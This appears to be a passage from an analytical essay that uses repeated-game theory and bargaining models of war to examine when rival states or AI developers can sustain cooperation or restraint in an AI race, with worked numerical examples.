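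Risk dominance strictly applies only to the two-strategy table, because Harsanyi and Selten defined it only for finite games, and Blonski and Spagnolo report that a mathematical obstacle prevents a direct extension to infinite ones. Harsanyi and Selten's theory also gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here would mean choosing cooperation whenever it is possible, but Harsanyi reversed that priority in 1995. Theorists therefore disagree about what rational players would do between 0.5 and 2/3, and Dal Bó and Fréchette turn to laboratory data for an answer in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016).

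The position of the band depends on how much the players gain from each other's cooperation. Suppose cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit of B. Cooperation is then an equilibrium when δ is at least c/B, and it is risk-dominant when δ exceeds 2c/(B + c), a condition that also appears in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals* (2013). The running example has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. If the benefit were 5, the band would run from 0.2 to 0.33, and δ would be above it for rivals with any reasonable prospect of meeting again.

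Because of the band, cooperation can break down well before the future becomes too short to sustain it. The earlier discount factor of 0.72, the product of 0.9 for patience and a 0.8 chance that the relationship lasts another year, requires each player to be 39% confident that the other will cooperate. If the chance that the relationship lasts falls to 0.7, the discount factor falls to 0.63 and the required confidence rises to 59%. Two players who each put the other's cooperation at 50% would then switch to defection, although neither payoffs nor trust had changed and mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium. Better evidence of each other's intentions could restore cooperation here, but not if the discount factor had fallen below 0.5.

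### Agreeing on the terms

The two-strategy table includes only one way to cooperate, but the full repeated game has many. Abram Demski argues in the forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* (2020) that the players therefore face both a bargaining problem and a trust problem.

Demski compares them to two friends who want to meet at a pub. Alice likes one pub twice as much as the other, and Bob has the opposite preference, but both care far more about being together. Meeting at either pub is an equilibrium. Neither pub is better for both of them, and if each goes to their own favorite, they miss each other.

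In the running example, Alice might insist on the lopsided pattern described earlier, in which she defects in every fourth round and Bob always cooperates. Bob would do better to accept than to defect forever, but he could make the same demand of Alice. If both back their demands with trigger strategies, they end up defecting forever, and each gets less than they would have by giving in. This can happen even when each correctly believes that the other is willing to cooperate, because they can still misjudge which terms the other will accept.

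Demski thinks that less drastic threats would help. A player has no reason to punish someone for cooperating more than expected, and forgiving strategies let players experiment until they find terms that suit them both. But a player who accepts every improvement on mutual defection will accept some very bad deals. As a compromise, Demski proposes that players have a standard of fairness and cooperate less, without stopping altogether, when an offer falls short of it. Two players with different standards then lose some of the gains from cooperation, but they lose less the closer their standards are.

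One reviewer of the post tested its argument on five common examples of the prisoner's dilemma. The Cold War nuclear arms race fitted well, since the superpowers negotiated a series of treaties, with inspections, and had to settle which weapons to limit and how large an arsenal each could keep. Advertising by rival companies was a bad fit because, although the companies might all gain by spending less, rules against collusion generally keep them from discussing it, so they have little chance of moving to a better equilibrium.

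Another reviewer raised the backward-induction objection, arguing that human lives have a known upper limit. Vanessa Kosoy replied, in part, that cooperation is almost an equilibrium even in a long game of known length. In the running example, two players who cooperate for 1,000 rounds get 3,000 points each. Either could gain at most one point by deviating from the trigger strategy, by defecting in the last round, and slightly imprecise players might not bother to do so.

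### Strategies that compete in a population

Evolutionary game theorists usually imagine a population whose members meet and play, and in which strategies that earn more become more common, without assuming that players calculate. The required confidence is then also the share of the population that must be trigger players for their strategy to spread. At a discount factor of 0.6, trigger players earn more than constant defectors and eventually take over if they make up over 67% of the population, but below 67% the defectors take over.

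Cooperation is less secure when more strategies are possible. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, challenged Axelrod's conclusion that strategies based on reciprocity are evolutionarily stable. A strategy is evolutionarily stable, in the strict sense, if a population that uses it will drive out any small group of newcomers who use a different one. A pure strategy never chooses at random. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* adds the condition that the players have long-term relationships, so the result applies to the high discount factors that make cooperation possible.

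The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem in terms of neutral mutants. For any strategy, there is another that behaves identically when the two meet, so the first cannot drive it out. In a population of trigger players, for example, unconditional cooperators do as well as everyone else because nobody defects. Their numbers can grow by chance, and a constant defector can exploit them forever. In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, a defector earns more than everyone else once unconditional cooperators exceed 44% of such a population.

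In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) simulate this process in a population of 20. The population spends much of its time in a mixture of Tit for Tat and unconditional cooperation, until chance produces enough unconditional cooperators for defectors to invade. They also warn that modelers can influence the result by choosing which strategies to include. When García and Traulsen replaced a set of three strategies with every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved but was somewhat less common.

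Reciprocity does better under weaker definitions of stability than under the strict one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bendor and Swistak require only that a small invasion not wipe out the original strategy. They show that when the future is long enough, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate at once can withstand invading groups almost as large as the original population. But strategies that support any level of cooperation, including none, can also meet this weaker condition, so we can't use it to predict how cooperative a population will become.

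The result changes again when players sometimes make mistakes. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd showed that a pure strategy can then be stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Mutants that were neutral without mistakes no longer are, because their responses to accidental defections now affect their payoffs. In *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Pujals (2020) looked for strategies that do well against any finite set of competitors when players are patient and mistakes are rare. They found that such strategies cannot be unforgiving, and that two players who use the same one cooperate. The trigger strategy fails this test. In the 2012 version of the paper, they cite a proof by Roger Myerson that the trigger strategy spreads from almost any starting point when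 its only competitor is constant defection and the discount factor is close to 1, but they also construct a competitor against which it almost never spreads.

In Skyrms's population models, stag hunting cannot spread when nearly everyone hunts hare, because the first few stag hunters do worse than everyone around them. Random mistakes can move the population from either equilibrium to the other, but when mistakes are rare the population spends nearly all its time hunting hare, the risk-dominant choice in his example. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning can favor cooperation, depending on the discount factor. In a population of 30 with a discount factor of 0.6, about 20 people would have to start cooperating by accident for cooperation to take over, while about 10 accidental defectors could end it. At 0.9, about 3 accidental cooperators would be enough, and it would take about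 27 accidental defectors to end cooperation. Random mistakes therefore favor cooperation above the 2/3 threshold and defection below it.

Skyrms found that restricting players to their neighbors doesn't sustain stag hunting. In a model by Glenn Ellison, players arranged in a circle still mostly hunt hare in the long run, and they reach that state faster than players who can meet anyone. Letting players choose their partners works better. In a model by Skyrms and Robin Pemantle, people start by meeting at random and become more likely to return to partners who brought them high payoffs. Stag hunters learn to meet other stag hunters, and hare hunters end up with each other. If people also occasionally copy whoever is doing best, stag hunting gradually takes over, as long as they change partners much faster than they change strategies.

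### Two large rivals

The United States and China cannot use this solution, because neither can replace the other with a more trustworthy rival. The results on evolutionary stability also do not apply to them directly, because those results describe a population in which one strategy slowly displaces another. A similar drift could still happen within one country. The ability to detect and punish violations costs money and brings no visible benefit while the other side is cooperating, so a government might let it decay and end up cooperating unconditionally.

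One of Skyrms's models is closer to the case of two rivals. A central player, whom he calls the Huntsman, meets everyone else in the group and changes strategy less often than they do. If the Huntsman switches from hare to stag, the whole group will probably follow within two rounds, and it will follow a switch back to hare just as quickly. A large rival might likewise try to end mutual defection by cooperating alone for a while. In the running example, it would get one point a round less than under mutual defection until the other side responded, and one point a round more afterwards. If a response were certain, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 could cooperate alone for six rounds and still come out ahead. But the other side gets 4 points a round in the meantime, and has no reason to respond unless it expects the offer to end.

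Bargaining matters more for two large rivals than for two identical players in a payoff table, because the rivals have to decide what counts as cooperation and may differ in wealth, technology and what they stand to lose. An agreement to pace AI development, for example, would have to specify whose safety research sets the pace and whether the developer who is behind may catch up first. Each side could want an agreement and still reject the other's terms.

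Rivals may also need different levels of confidence that the other will cooperate. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and B has one of 0.6, so A needs 11% confidence and B needs 67%. B would defect if it thought A was equally likely to cooperate or defect. But if B knows how little confidence A needs, then by Harsanyi and Selten's reasoning it would put the chance that A will cooperate at 89%, which is enough for B. A would put the chance that B will cooperate at 33%, which is enough for A. One side's patience can therefore make cooperation safe for a less patient rival who knows about it.

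A government that plans only for the worst case will still always defect. In Skyrms's table, the worst result of the trigger strategy is 4 and the worst result of always defecting is 5, and this one-point gap stays the same however long the future is. Skyrms identifies a player who reasons this way with Hobbes's Fool. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that such caution makes more sense in a zero-sum game, where the opponent gains whatever the player loses, than in a stag hunt, where the other hunter may be happy to see the player do well. Worst-case planning is therefore easier to defend if only one side can win.

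## What a decisive lead changes in the calculation

A decisive lead in AI could leave a rivalry with only one winner. People who expect such a lead to end cooperation often have four separate worries. The contest may soon end for reasons neither rival controls, which leaves less future cooperation to protect. One rival may win the contest by betraying the other. The loser could not retaliate, so betrayal would do more harm. Nobody could make the winner share the gains afterwards. Some of these effects can remove the cooperative equilibrium, while others leave it in place but raise the level of trust it requires.

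Suppose both players have a discount factor of 0.8 and choose between the trigger strategy and always defecting. Two trigger players get 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 points each, and two constant defectors get 10 each. When the two types meet, the defector gets 4 now and 8 later, for a total of 12, and the trigger player gets 1 + 8 = 9. Cooperating therefore gains 3 points against a trigger player and loses 1 point against a defector, so a player needs to be at least 1/(1 + 3) = 25% confident that the other will play the trigger strategy. The probabilities and prizes in the rest of this calculation are illustrations, not estimates.

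### An end that neither side controls

Suppose the 0.8 reflects patience alone, and that after each round the contest also has a probability h of ending for outside reasons, such as a third developer overtaking both rivals. Their payoffs after that do not depend on how they treated each other. The discount factor is then 0.8(1 − h). Cooperation stops being risk-dominant when the discount factor drops below 2/3, which requires h to exceed 1/6. It stops being an equilibrium when the discount factor drops below 0.5, which requires h to exceed 0.375.

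| Chance of an outside ending after each round | Average length of the contest | Discount factor | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.80 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10 rounds | 0.72 | 39% |
| 1/6 | 6 rounds | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 rounds | 0.60 | 67% |
| 0.375 | 2.7 rounds | 0.50 | 100% |

Rivals who play one round a year could still have a cooperative equilibrium if they expected the game to last only three more years on average, but each would need to be 88% confident that the other would cooperate. Cooperation is in more danger if h, the chance of the game ending, grows over time. If both rivals can foresee a date after which h will stay above 0.375, they can reason backwards from that date to defection today, as in Benoît and Krishna's example of a falling discount factor.

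A disaster that racing makes more likely would work differently, because the rivals' own conduct would then change h.

### A betrayal that wins

Now suppose that nothing external ends the contest, but a player who defects on a cooperator has a probability q of gaining a decisive lead before the next round. If that happens, the rest of the game is worth 40 points to the winner and 0 to the loser. If it doesn't, the betrayed player retaliates, and each player can expect only the 10 points from mutual defection.

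A player who defects on a trigger player can then expect

4 + 0.8[40q + 10(1 − q)] = 12 + 24q.

Cooperating is still worth 15, so defecting is better when q, the chance of winning outright, exceeds 0.125. Above that threshold, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, even though the players are as patient as before.

This threshold depends on the size of the prize. The 40 points equal 8 points a round forever, twice the temptation payoff. If a lead were worth only 20 points, cooperation could survive a q of up to 0.375, but with a prize of 100 it would fail once q exceeded about 0.04. Two people who agree on how likely a lead is could therefore disagree about whether cooperation survives, because they value the lead differently.

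More patience makes cooperation only slightly easier to sustain. With a prize of 8 points a round, the threshold rises from 0.125 to only 1/6 even if the players care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Above 1/6, cooperation is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, because more patient players also put more value on the future prize.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) makes the same point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Repetition cannot help them, however long the future is, because a dead victim cannot retaliate. The equivalent between states is a large advantage from striking first. In Fearon's model, such an advantage rules out every stable agreement only if attacking rather than defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined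 costs of war, measured as a share of what they are fighting over.

He doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. Europe's leaders exaggerated the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but he finds no sign that they thought one side would always want to attack, and the same states had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages more plausibly shrink the set of agreements that both sides would keep, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

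The illustration also assumes that players who both defect keep each other from gaining a lead. If racing instead gave each an even chance of the prize, each could expect 20 points from racing, more than the 15 from cooperating. They would then have no common interest in restraint unless racing had some other drawback. Models of a race that somebody must win are of this kind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), for example, exactly one of two countries reaches AGI first.

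### A loser who cannot retaliate

A player who cooperates with a defector used to get 1 point in the first round and the value of mutual defection afterwards. With a probability q of losing everything, the player can now expect only

1 + 0.8 × 10(1 − q) = 9 − 8q.

Defecting against a defector is still worth 10, so the loss from misplaced trust rises from 1 point to 1 + 8q. The gain from cooperating with a trigger player falls from 3 points to 3 − 24q, because betrayal has become more tempting. The required confidence is therefore (1 + 8q)/(4 − 16q).

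| Chance that betrayal brings a decisive lead | Gain from cooperating with a trigger player | Loss from cooperating with a defector | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 0.025 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 44% |
| 0.0625 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 75% |
| 0.125 | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |

At a q of 0.1, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a player needs to be 75% confident that the other will cooperate before trying it, up from 25%. A payoff of 40 for winning would by itself raise the required confidence to 62.5%, and a payoff of 0 for losing would by itself raise it to 37.5%. Cooperation stops being risk-dominant at a q of 0.0625, half the level at which it stops being an equilibrium.

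Fear of losing can never restore a true prisoner's dilemma by itself. Suppose a decisive defeat is worth −40 points instead of 0, because the loser also forfeits its independence. At a q of 0.1, the confidence a player needs in the other's cooperation before cooperating rises from 75% to 89%. But mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium up to the same q of 0.125, since a player who is sure the other will cooperate does not expect to lose. If losing the AI race would be catastrophic, then, rivals need more trust to cooperate, but they are not bound to defect. To show that a rival is bound to defect, one would have to show that winning is attractive enough.

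In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argues that states can take some risk in trusting each other to cooperate, partly because they are harder to destroy than the individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. A state that survives a betrayal can rearm, find allies and retaliate. If a rival had a decisive lead, a state would be as vulnerable as one of those individuals.

In the ordinary repeated game, sufficiently patient players need almost no trust in each other. With a discount factor of 0.9, each needs to be only 11% confident in the other. If betrayal also has a 10% chance of winning 8 points a round forever, the required confidence at that discount factor is 52%, and even players who barely discount the future must be at least a third confident in each other.

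Fearon is more optimistic about situations in which each side would attack only if it expected the other to. He calls this a stag hunt and thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to solve it by talking if coordination were their only problem. In the repeated game, however, a player who plans to defect also has reason to promise cooperation. At a q of 0.1, the gain from a false promise rises from 2 points to 4.4, so promises become weaker evidence when the two sides need more reassurance.

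Small risks can also combine. A 10% chance of an outside ending raises the required confidence from 25% to 39%, and a 5% chance that betrayal wins raises it to 44%. Neither risk alone is enough to make a player with even odds defect, but together they raise the required confidence to 76%, provided that the winner's prize is secure once won. Cooperation is then still an equilibrium, but barely.

### A winner who cannot promise to share

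The winner in this example has 40 points. If it could guarantee the loser 10 of them, as much as the loser would have received from mutual defection, the required confidence at a q of 0.1 would fall from 75% to 42%. Cooperation would then remain an equilibrium up to a q of about 0.19. But once the lead is decisive, the winner would give up 10 points and gain nothing by keeping this promise, because the loser can no longer punish a refusal. A rival who can foresee this has no reason to trust the promise.

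Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon uses it to explain preventive war, in which a state that expects to become weaker attacks while it still can. The state fears the peace terms it will have to accept from a stronger rival, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Before the First World War, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but everyone could see that it would have little reason to keep the promise once its army had grown. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

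This can happen even when, as in Fearon's model, both sides know each other's motives perfectly and neither wants conquest for its own sake. Evidence of good intentions helps in a stag hunt but does little here, because even a well-meaning government will want better terms once it can get them.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalises the argument. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side could secure by force grows, in a single round, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose A and B share a territory worth 1 point a year, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year and a 90% chance from next year on.

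If B fights now, it can expect half of 0.8, or 0.4 points a year. If B waits, it can have at most the whole territory this year. From next year A can secure 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 points a year by force, which leaves 0.28 for B.

| B's discount factor | Value to B of fighting now | Most that B can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 3.52 |

The more patient version of B attacks. Both sides would prefer an equal split every year, which is worth 5 points to each at a discount factor of 0.9, but A would abandon the split next year. The political scientist Tingley likewise finds that, in bargaining generally, a higher chance of further dealings makes war more likely when one side expects to grow stronger. Although a long future supports cooperation when it lets players punish betrayal, it undermines cooperation when one of them expects to spend that future at the other's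 mercy.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and argues that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it. The table of trigger players and defectors leaves out the option to attack. A state that is falling behind could cooperate, race or attack, and a decisive lead would make cooperating riskier and attacking more tempting.

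The same reasoning helps settle when a state should care how much its rival gains. Scholars have long disagreed over whether states reject profitable agreements because a rival would profit more. Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), attributes this concern to the constraints states face rather than, as earlier writers had, to their preferences. Cooperation collapses when a state would lose so little by fighting that it could use its gains to attack its rival. It becomes possible again once force is no longer a realistic option.

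Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, adds that relative gains block an agreement only if the two sides also cannot divide the benefits so as to preserve the existing balance of power. An extra point for a rival does harm only if the rival can use it to raise q, as a developer might by spending extra revenue on computing power.

### Long horizons and hard bargaining

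If a decisive lead does harm by shortening the future, a longer future should help cooperation. Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane defended this view in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), listing long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about others' actions and quick feedback among the conditions that help. Two states might leave each other's spy satellites alone, for instance, because each knows the other could shoot down its satellites in return. International institutions would then be useful because they give states regular dealings and make it easier for them to check on each other.

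Fearon's 1998 article is largely a reply to this view. He agrees that a long horizon makes an agreement easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes rivals bargain harder over the terms. In his model, two states choose between two possible deals and then enforce the chosen one in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As with Demski's two friends and their pubs, each has a different favorite, so each holds out, hoping the other will give in. A patient state has more to gain by holding out, because it will enjoy the better terms for longer, and loses less by waiting.

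In one of Fearon's examples, each state loses 5 points a year without a deal, gets 1 a year under the deal it prefers, and gets 0 a year under the other. If the states discount the future by 10% a year and do not settle at once, they take a year on average to agree. The same formula gives an average delay of two years at a 5% discount rate and ten years at 1%.

These figures describe the model's slowest equilibrium, and the states settle sooner in others. The model also allows only two deals, so the states cannot compromise. Fearon acknowledges that when compromise is possible, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay. His argument is best read as showing that a long future can produce a harmful stalemate, not that it usually does.

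Rivals might therefore settle quickly as the end of the contest approaches, provided that enough time remains to enforce the deal. But a rival that expects to be stronger later has a reason to wait. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this advantage was "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as a decision to hold out for better terms, despite the cost of the arms race. An AI developer that expects to pull ahead has a similar reason to postpone an agreement, while its rival has reason to want one immediately.

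A decisive lead would also be hard to divide. Fearon describes a related problem in civil wars, where the faction that gains control of the government may be able to eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them with a single betrayal. The others could not then retaliate, so a power-sharing agreement is hard to enforce and the factions fight over who will hold power alone. Rivals who see AI this way may bargain over who gets to be first, which leaves little room for compromise.

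A lack of serious negotiation is hard to interpret for the same reason. As Fearon points out, states that expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms, so scholars can mostly study only negotiations in which enforcement looked manageable.

### Faster detection and shorter rounds

A round lasts as long as it takes a player to notice a betrayal and respond. Suppose a round lasts a year, and a year of undetected betrayal brings a 10% chance of a decisive lead. If the rivals can detect and answer a betrayal in half a year, the required confidence falls from 75% to 28%. If they can do so in three months, the required confidence falls to 12%. This assumes that the chance of a lead grows steadily until the rival responds, and that the response stops it from growing further.

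Slower detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the betrayed player finds out only after two years, a defector can expect about 17.6 points against 15 for cooperating, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. If no decisive lead were possible, players with the same discount factor could still sustain cooperation with a three-year lag.

Shorter rounds also offset the risk that an outside event will end the contest. With yearly rounds, a 37.5% annual chance of such an ending makes cooperation barely possible. With quarterly rounds and the same annual risk, the discount factor from one round to the next is 0.84, and the required confidence is only 19%. Cooperation depends on how many times the rivals can observe and respond to each other before the contest ends, and a three-year contest may allow many rounds.

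In Fearon's 1998 model, an agreement's enforceability depends on the detection lag multiplied by the annual discount rate, so halving the lag helps enforcement as much as halving the discount rate. But the average delay in bargaining depends only on the discount rate, not the lag. Better monitoring is therefore a safer remedy than lowering the discount rate, because it makes a deal easier to enforce without giving either side a new reason to hold out for better terms.

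Fearon cites two arms-control agreements that depended on each side being able to detect violations. Under the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could each easily tell if the other resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and could resume its own in reply. Spy satellites later allowed both to check limits on missiles without sending inspectors. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections on its territory because it did not trust American promises that the inspectors would not spy. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Inspections of AI developers could raise the same suspicion, since an inspector who learns enough to verify a limit may also learn something that helps a rival catch up.

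### Cutting a large step into small ones

Schelling's suggestion to divide a large bargain into smaller ones also applies to a decisive lead. Suppose an agreement requires a single act of restraint, and a rival who breaks it has a 20% chance of winning outright. In the running example, no amount of patience can sustain cooperation at those odds. If the players instead divide the agreement into ten stages and check each one before starting the next, a betrayal at any stage might bring only a 2% chance of winning before the other side responds. The required confidence would then be 32%.

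This works only if the advantage can be divided too. If the first nine of ten stages bring no advantage and the last brings all of it, the players face the original problem at the final stage, and they know this from the start. They also need a reason to cooperate after the last stage, such as further agreements. Otherwise, by backward induction, they will expect defection at the last stage and so defect at every earlier one.

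Work on shifting power supports the idea and its limit. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that also affects their military strength, so each concession weakens the state that makes it. If small concessions change the balance of power only slightly, the states never fight, and the weaker one gives up its territory piece by piece. They may fight if gaining a particular piece of land, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in strength. Powell calculates that the jump has to be fairly large to guarantee a war. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, the stronger side's chance of winning has to rise by at least 25 percentage points at once.

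Gradual change can let A and B avoid a war. At a discount factor of 0.9, B attacks if A's chance of winning will jump from 50% to 90% next year. But if it will rise to 70% next year and 90% the year after, B can get up to 4.17 points by waiting, more than the 4 it gets from fighting. For AI, small steps would therefore be more useful if capabilities and their military uses improve gradually than if a single advance accounts for most of the improvement.

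A side that is pulling ahead can also give something up before its lead is complete. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to transfer or limit the sources of its new strength to prevent an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. Such a transfer is more credible than a promise to share later, because the rival already has its share when the balance shifts. A leading AI developer could in principle share computing power or access to its models in the same way, although this might help the rival race.

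The remedy the players need depends on how likely betrayal is to win. In the illustration with a prize of 40, players who each see a 50% chance that the other will cooperate will cooperate themselves as long as betrayal has less than a 6.25% chance of winning. Between 6.25% and 12.5%, they will defect, but mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, and better evidence of each other's intentions could restore it. Above 12.5%, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma again, so reassurance no longer helps. The rivals would have to detect betrayal sooner, divide the agreement into smaller steps or make winning less valuable.

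## Models in which the first to build AGI wins a prize

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. According to Abraham and colleagues, it relates rival teams' safety precautions to their research ability, their enmity and what they know about each other, but does not explain why the teams invest in the race.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the motive is a prize for whichever of two countries builds AGI first. In the earlier illustration, a player could win the 40-point prize only by betraying the other. In this model one country always wins, so restraint affects only which country wins and how dangerous the result is.

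### One choice

Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk, without knowing the other's choice. The country that builds AGI first gets A. The other gets B, because it can still adopt AGI later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

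Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. Two countries at the baseline pace can each expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 points. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66.

| | Other keeps to baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **Accelerate** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 80 points more than losing, so the better odds are worth 16 points, or (0.5 − x)(A − B) in general. If the rival stays at baseline, the country also loses the 10 points of c by accelerating, which leaves a gain of 6. If the rival accelerates, the country gains the full 16, because both countries lose c whether or not it accelerates too.

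The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c. If c is larger, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and specifically a stag hunt. With a c of 20, for example, a country that accelerates alone gets 56 instead of 60, so it has no reason to accelerate if its rival holds back. Abraham and colleagues describe mutual restraint as just as stable as mutual acceleration in this case, since neither country gains by changing course alone. But restraint is riskier, because a country that holds back while its rival accelerates gets 16 points less than if it had accelerated too. It therefore needs to be at least 16/20 = 80% confident that its rival will hold back. If it thought its rival was equally likely to hold back or accelerate, it would hold back only if c were at least 32, twice the 16 points that a better chance of winning is worth.

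In Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries suffer a disaster of size c whenever either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. Suppose instead that the disaster happens only when an accelerating country wins. Against a rival that accelerates, a country that holds back then has a 30% chance of preventing the disaster, and it should hold back if c is above about 53. Whether a country should always answer acceleration with acceleration therefore depends on whether winning at the slower pace would make the outcome safer.

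### A race that can end in any round

In each round of the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive with probability p. When that happens, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and choose again. If both stay at baseline, each earns C, and if both accelerate, each earns D. If only one accelerates, it earns F and the other earns E. When AGI does arrive, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot game and the game ends. There is no discounting apart from p.

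On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass without AGI before it arrives. Two countries that always hold back can therefore each expect

(A + B)/2 + [p/(1 − p)]C,

and two that always accelerate can each expect

(A + B)/2 − c + [p/(1 − p)]D.

Now suppose that both follow a trigger strategy, and one considers accelerating. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives in this round and the country benefits from its better odds. With probability p it earns F, and both countries accelerate from then on. It can therefore expect as much as a country that always accelerates against an accelerating rival, plus

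p(F − D) + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

Comparing this total with the value of holding back gives the condition for restraint:

(1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c + [p/(1 − p)](C − D) − p(F − D).

The left side is the value of the better odds, which matter only if AGI arrives before the other country responds. On the right side, c counts in full, because after a betrayal both countries race until AGI arrives and are then certain to incur it. The second term is the interim income that both lose by racing, and the third is the betrayer's extra income in the first round. E is absent for the same reason the sucker's payoff was absent from the 0.5 threshold.

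The interim returns are the running example's stage payoffs, with C = 3, D = 2, F = 4 and E = 1. The required confidence in the last column depends on E.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round (p) | Average rounds until AGI | Left side | Right side | Is restraint an equilibrium? | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.6 | 17.2 | Yes | 14% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 10.9 | Yes | 47% |
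| 0.5 | 2 | 8.0 | 10.0 | Yes | 81% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 9.8 | No | None is enough |

Here p serves as the shadow of the future, because it is the chance of another round in which to retaliate. As p approaches 1, restraint is possible whenever C exceeds D, and as p approaches 0, the condition becomes the one-shot test. With these numbers, restraint stops being an equilibrium when p falls below about 0.38, but a country that thinks its rival is as likely to hold back as not will stop holding back once p falls below about 0.68.

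Restraint can survive even when the countries expect AGI in only two rounds. The interim returns contribute almost nothing, since without them the threshold would be 0.375. Nearly all of the deterrence comes from the harm that a dangerous AGI would do to both countries. A betrayer gets at most a brief chance to improve its odds of winning but makes a dangerous AGI certain. However, racing in response to a betrayal would hurt the victim too. At a p of 0.5, each country would be 11 points better off if both returned to the baseline pace after a betrayal than if they raced to the end, so a betrayer might hope for forgiveness.

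Restraint still depends on the threat of retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that commit to one pace until AGI arrives, whatever the other does. With the numbers above, restraint is then not an equilibrium at any p, because accelerating alone yields a higher payoff both before AGI (4 against 3) and when it arrives (66 against 60).

### Sharing the prize

The left side of the condition also shrinks if A and B are closer together. At a p of 0.3, restraint fails when the winner gets 100 and the loser 20. If the winner hands over 10 points, the prizes become 90 and 30, the left side falls from 11.2 to 8.4, and restraint is an equilibrium again. But each country must still be 86% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If the winner handed over about 23 points, a country would hold back even if it saw only a 50% chance that its rival would.

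Sharing can therefore make up for a short future, because it reduces what a player gains by betraying a rival in the rounds that remain. If the winner handed over more than 15 points, even the one-shot game would be a stag hunt.

Because of the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, the loser's share has to be out of the winner's control before anyone wins. Countries or companies could arrange this by sharing the research itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early makes a company more likely, but not certain, to win a commercial prize. A company that is a year ahead of both rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with about 33% if all three are level.

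Even this moderate advantage can drive a fast race. In Gan's main scenario, the prize makes up half of what the companies stand to gain, and racing brings a 75% chance of catastrophe. Halving the prize's share cuts that chance to 49%. If speed had no effect on who won, the chance would be 12%, not far above the 6% under a common limit that maximizes the companies' joint payoff. In the ideal case, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace that maximizes their joint payoff. Gan notes that publication would fall short of this in practice, because companies would delay some findings or keep them private, and foreign rivals could read the rest.

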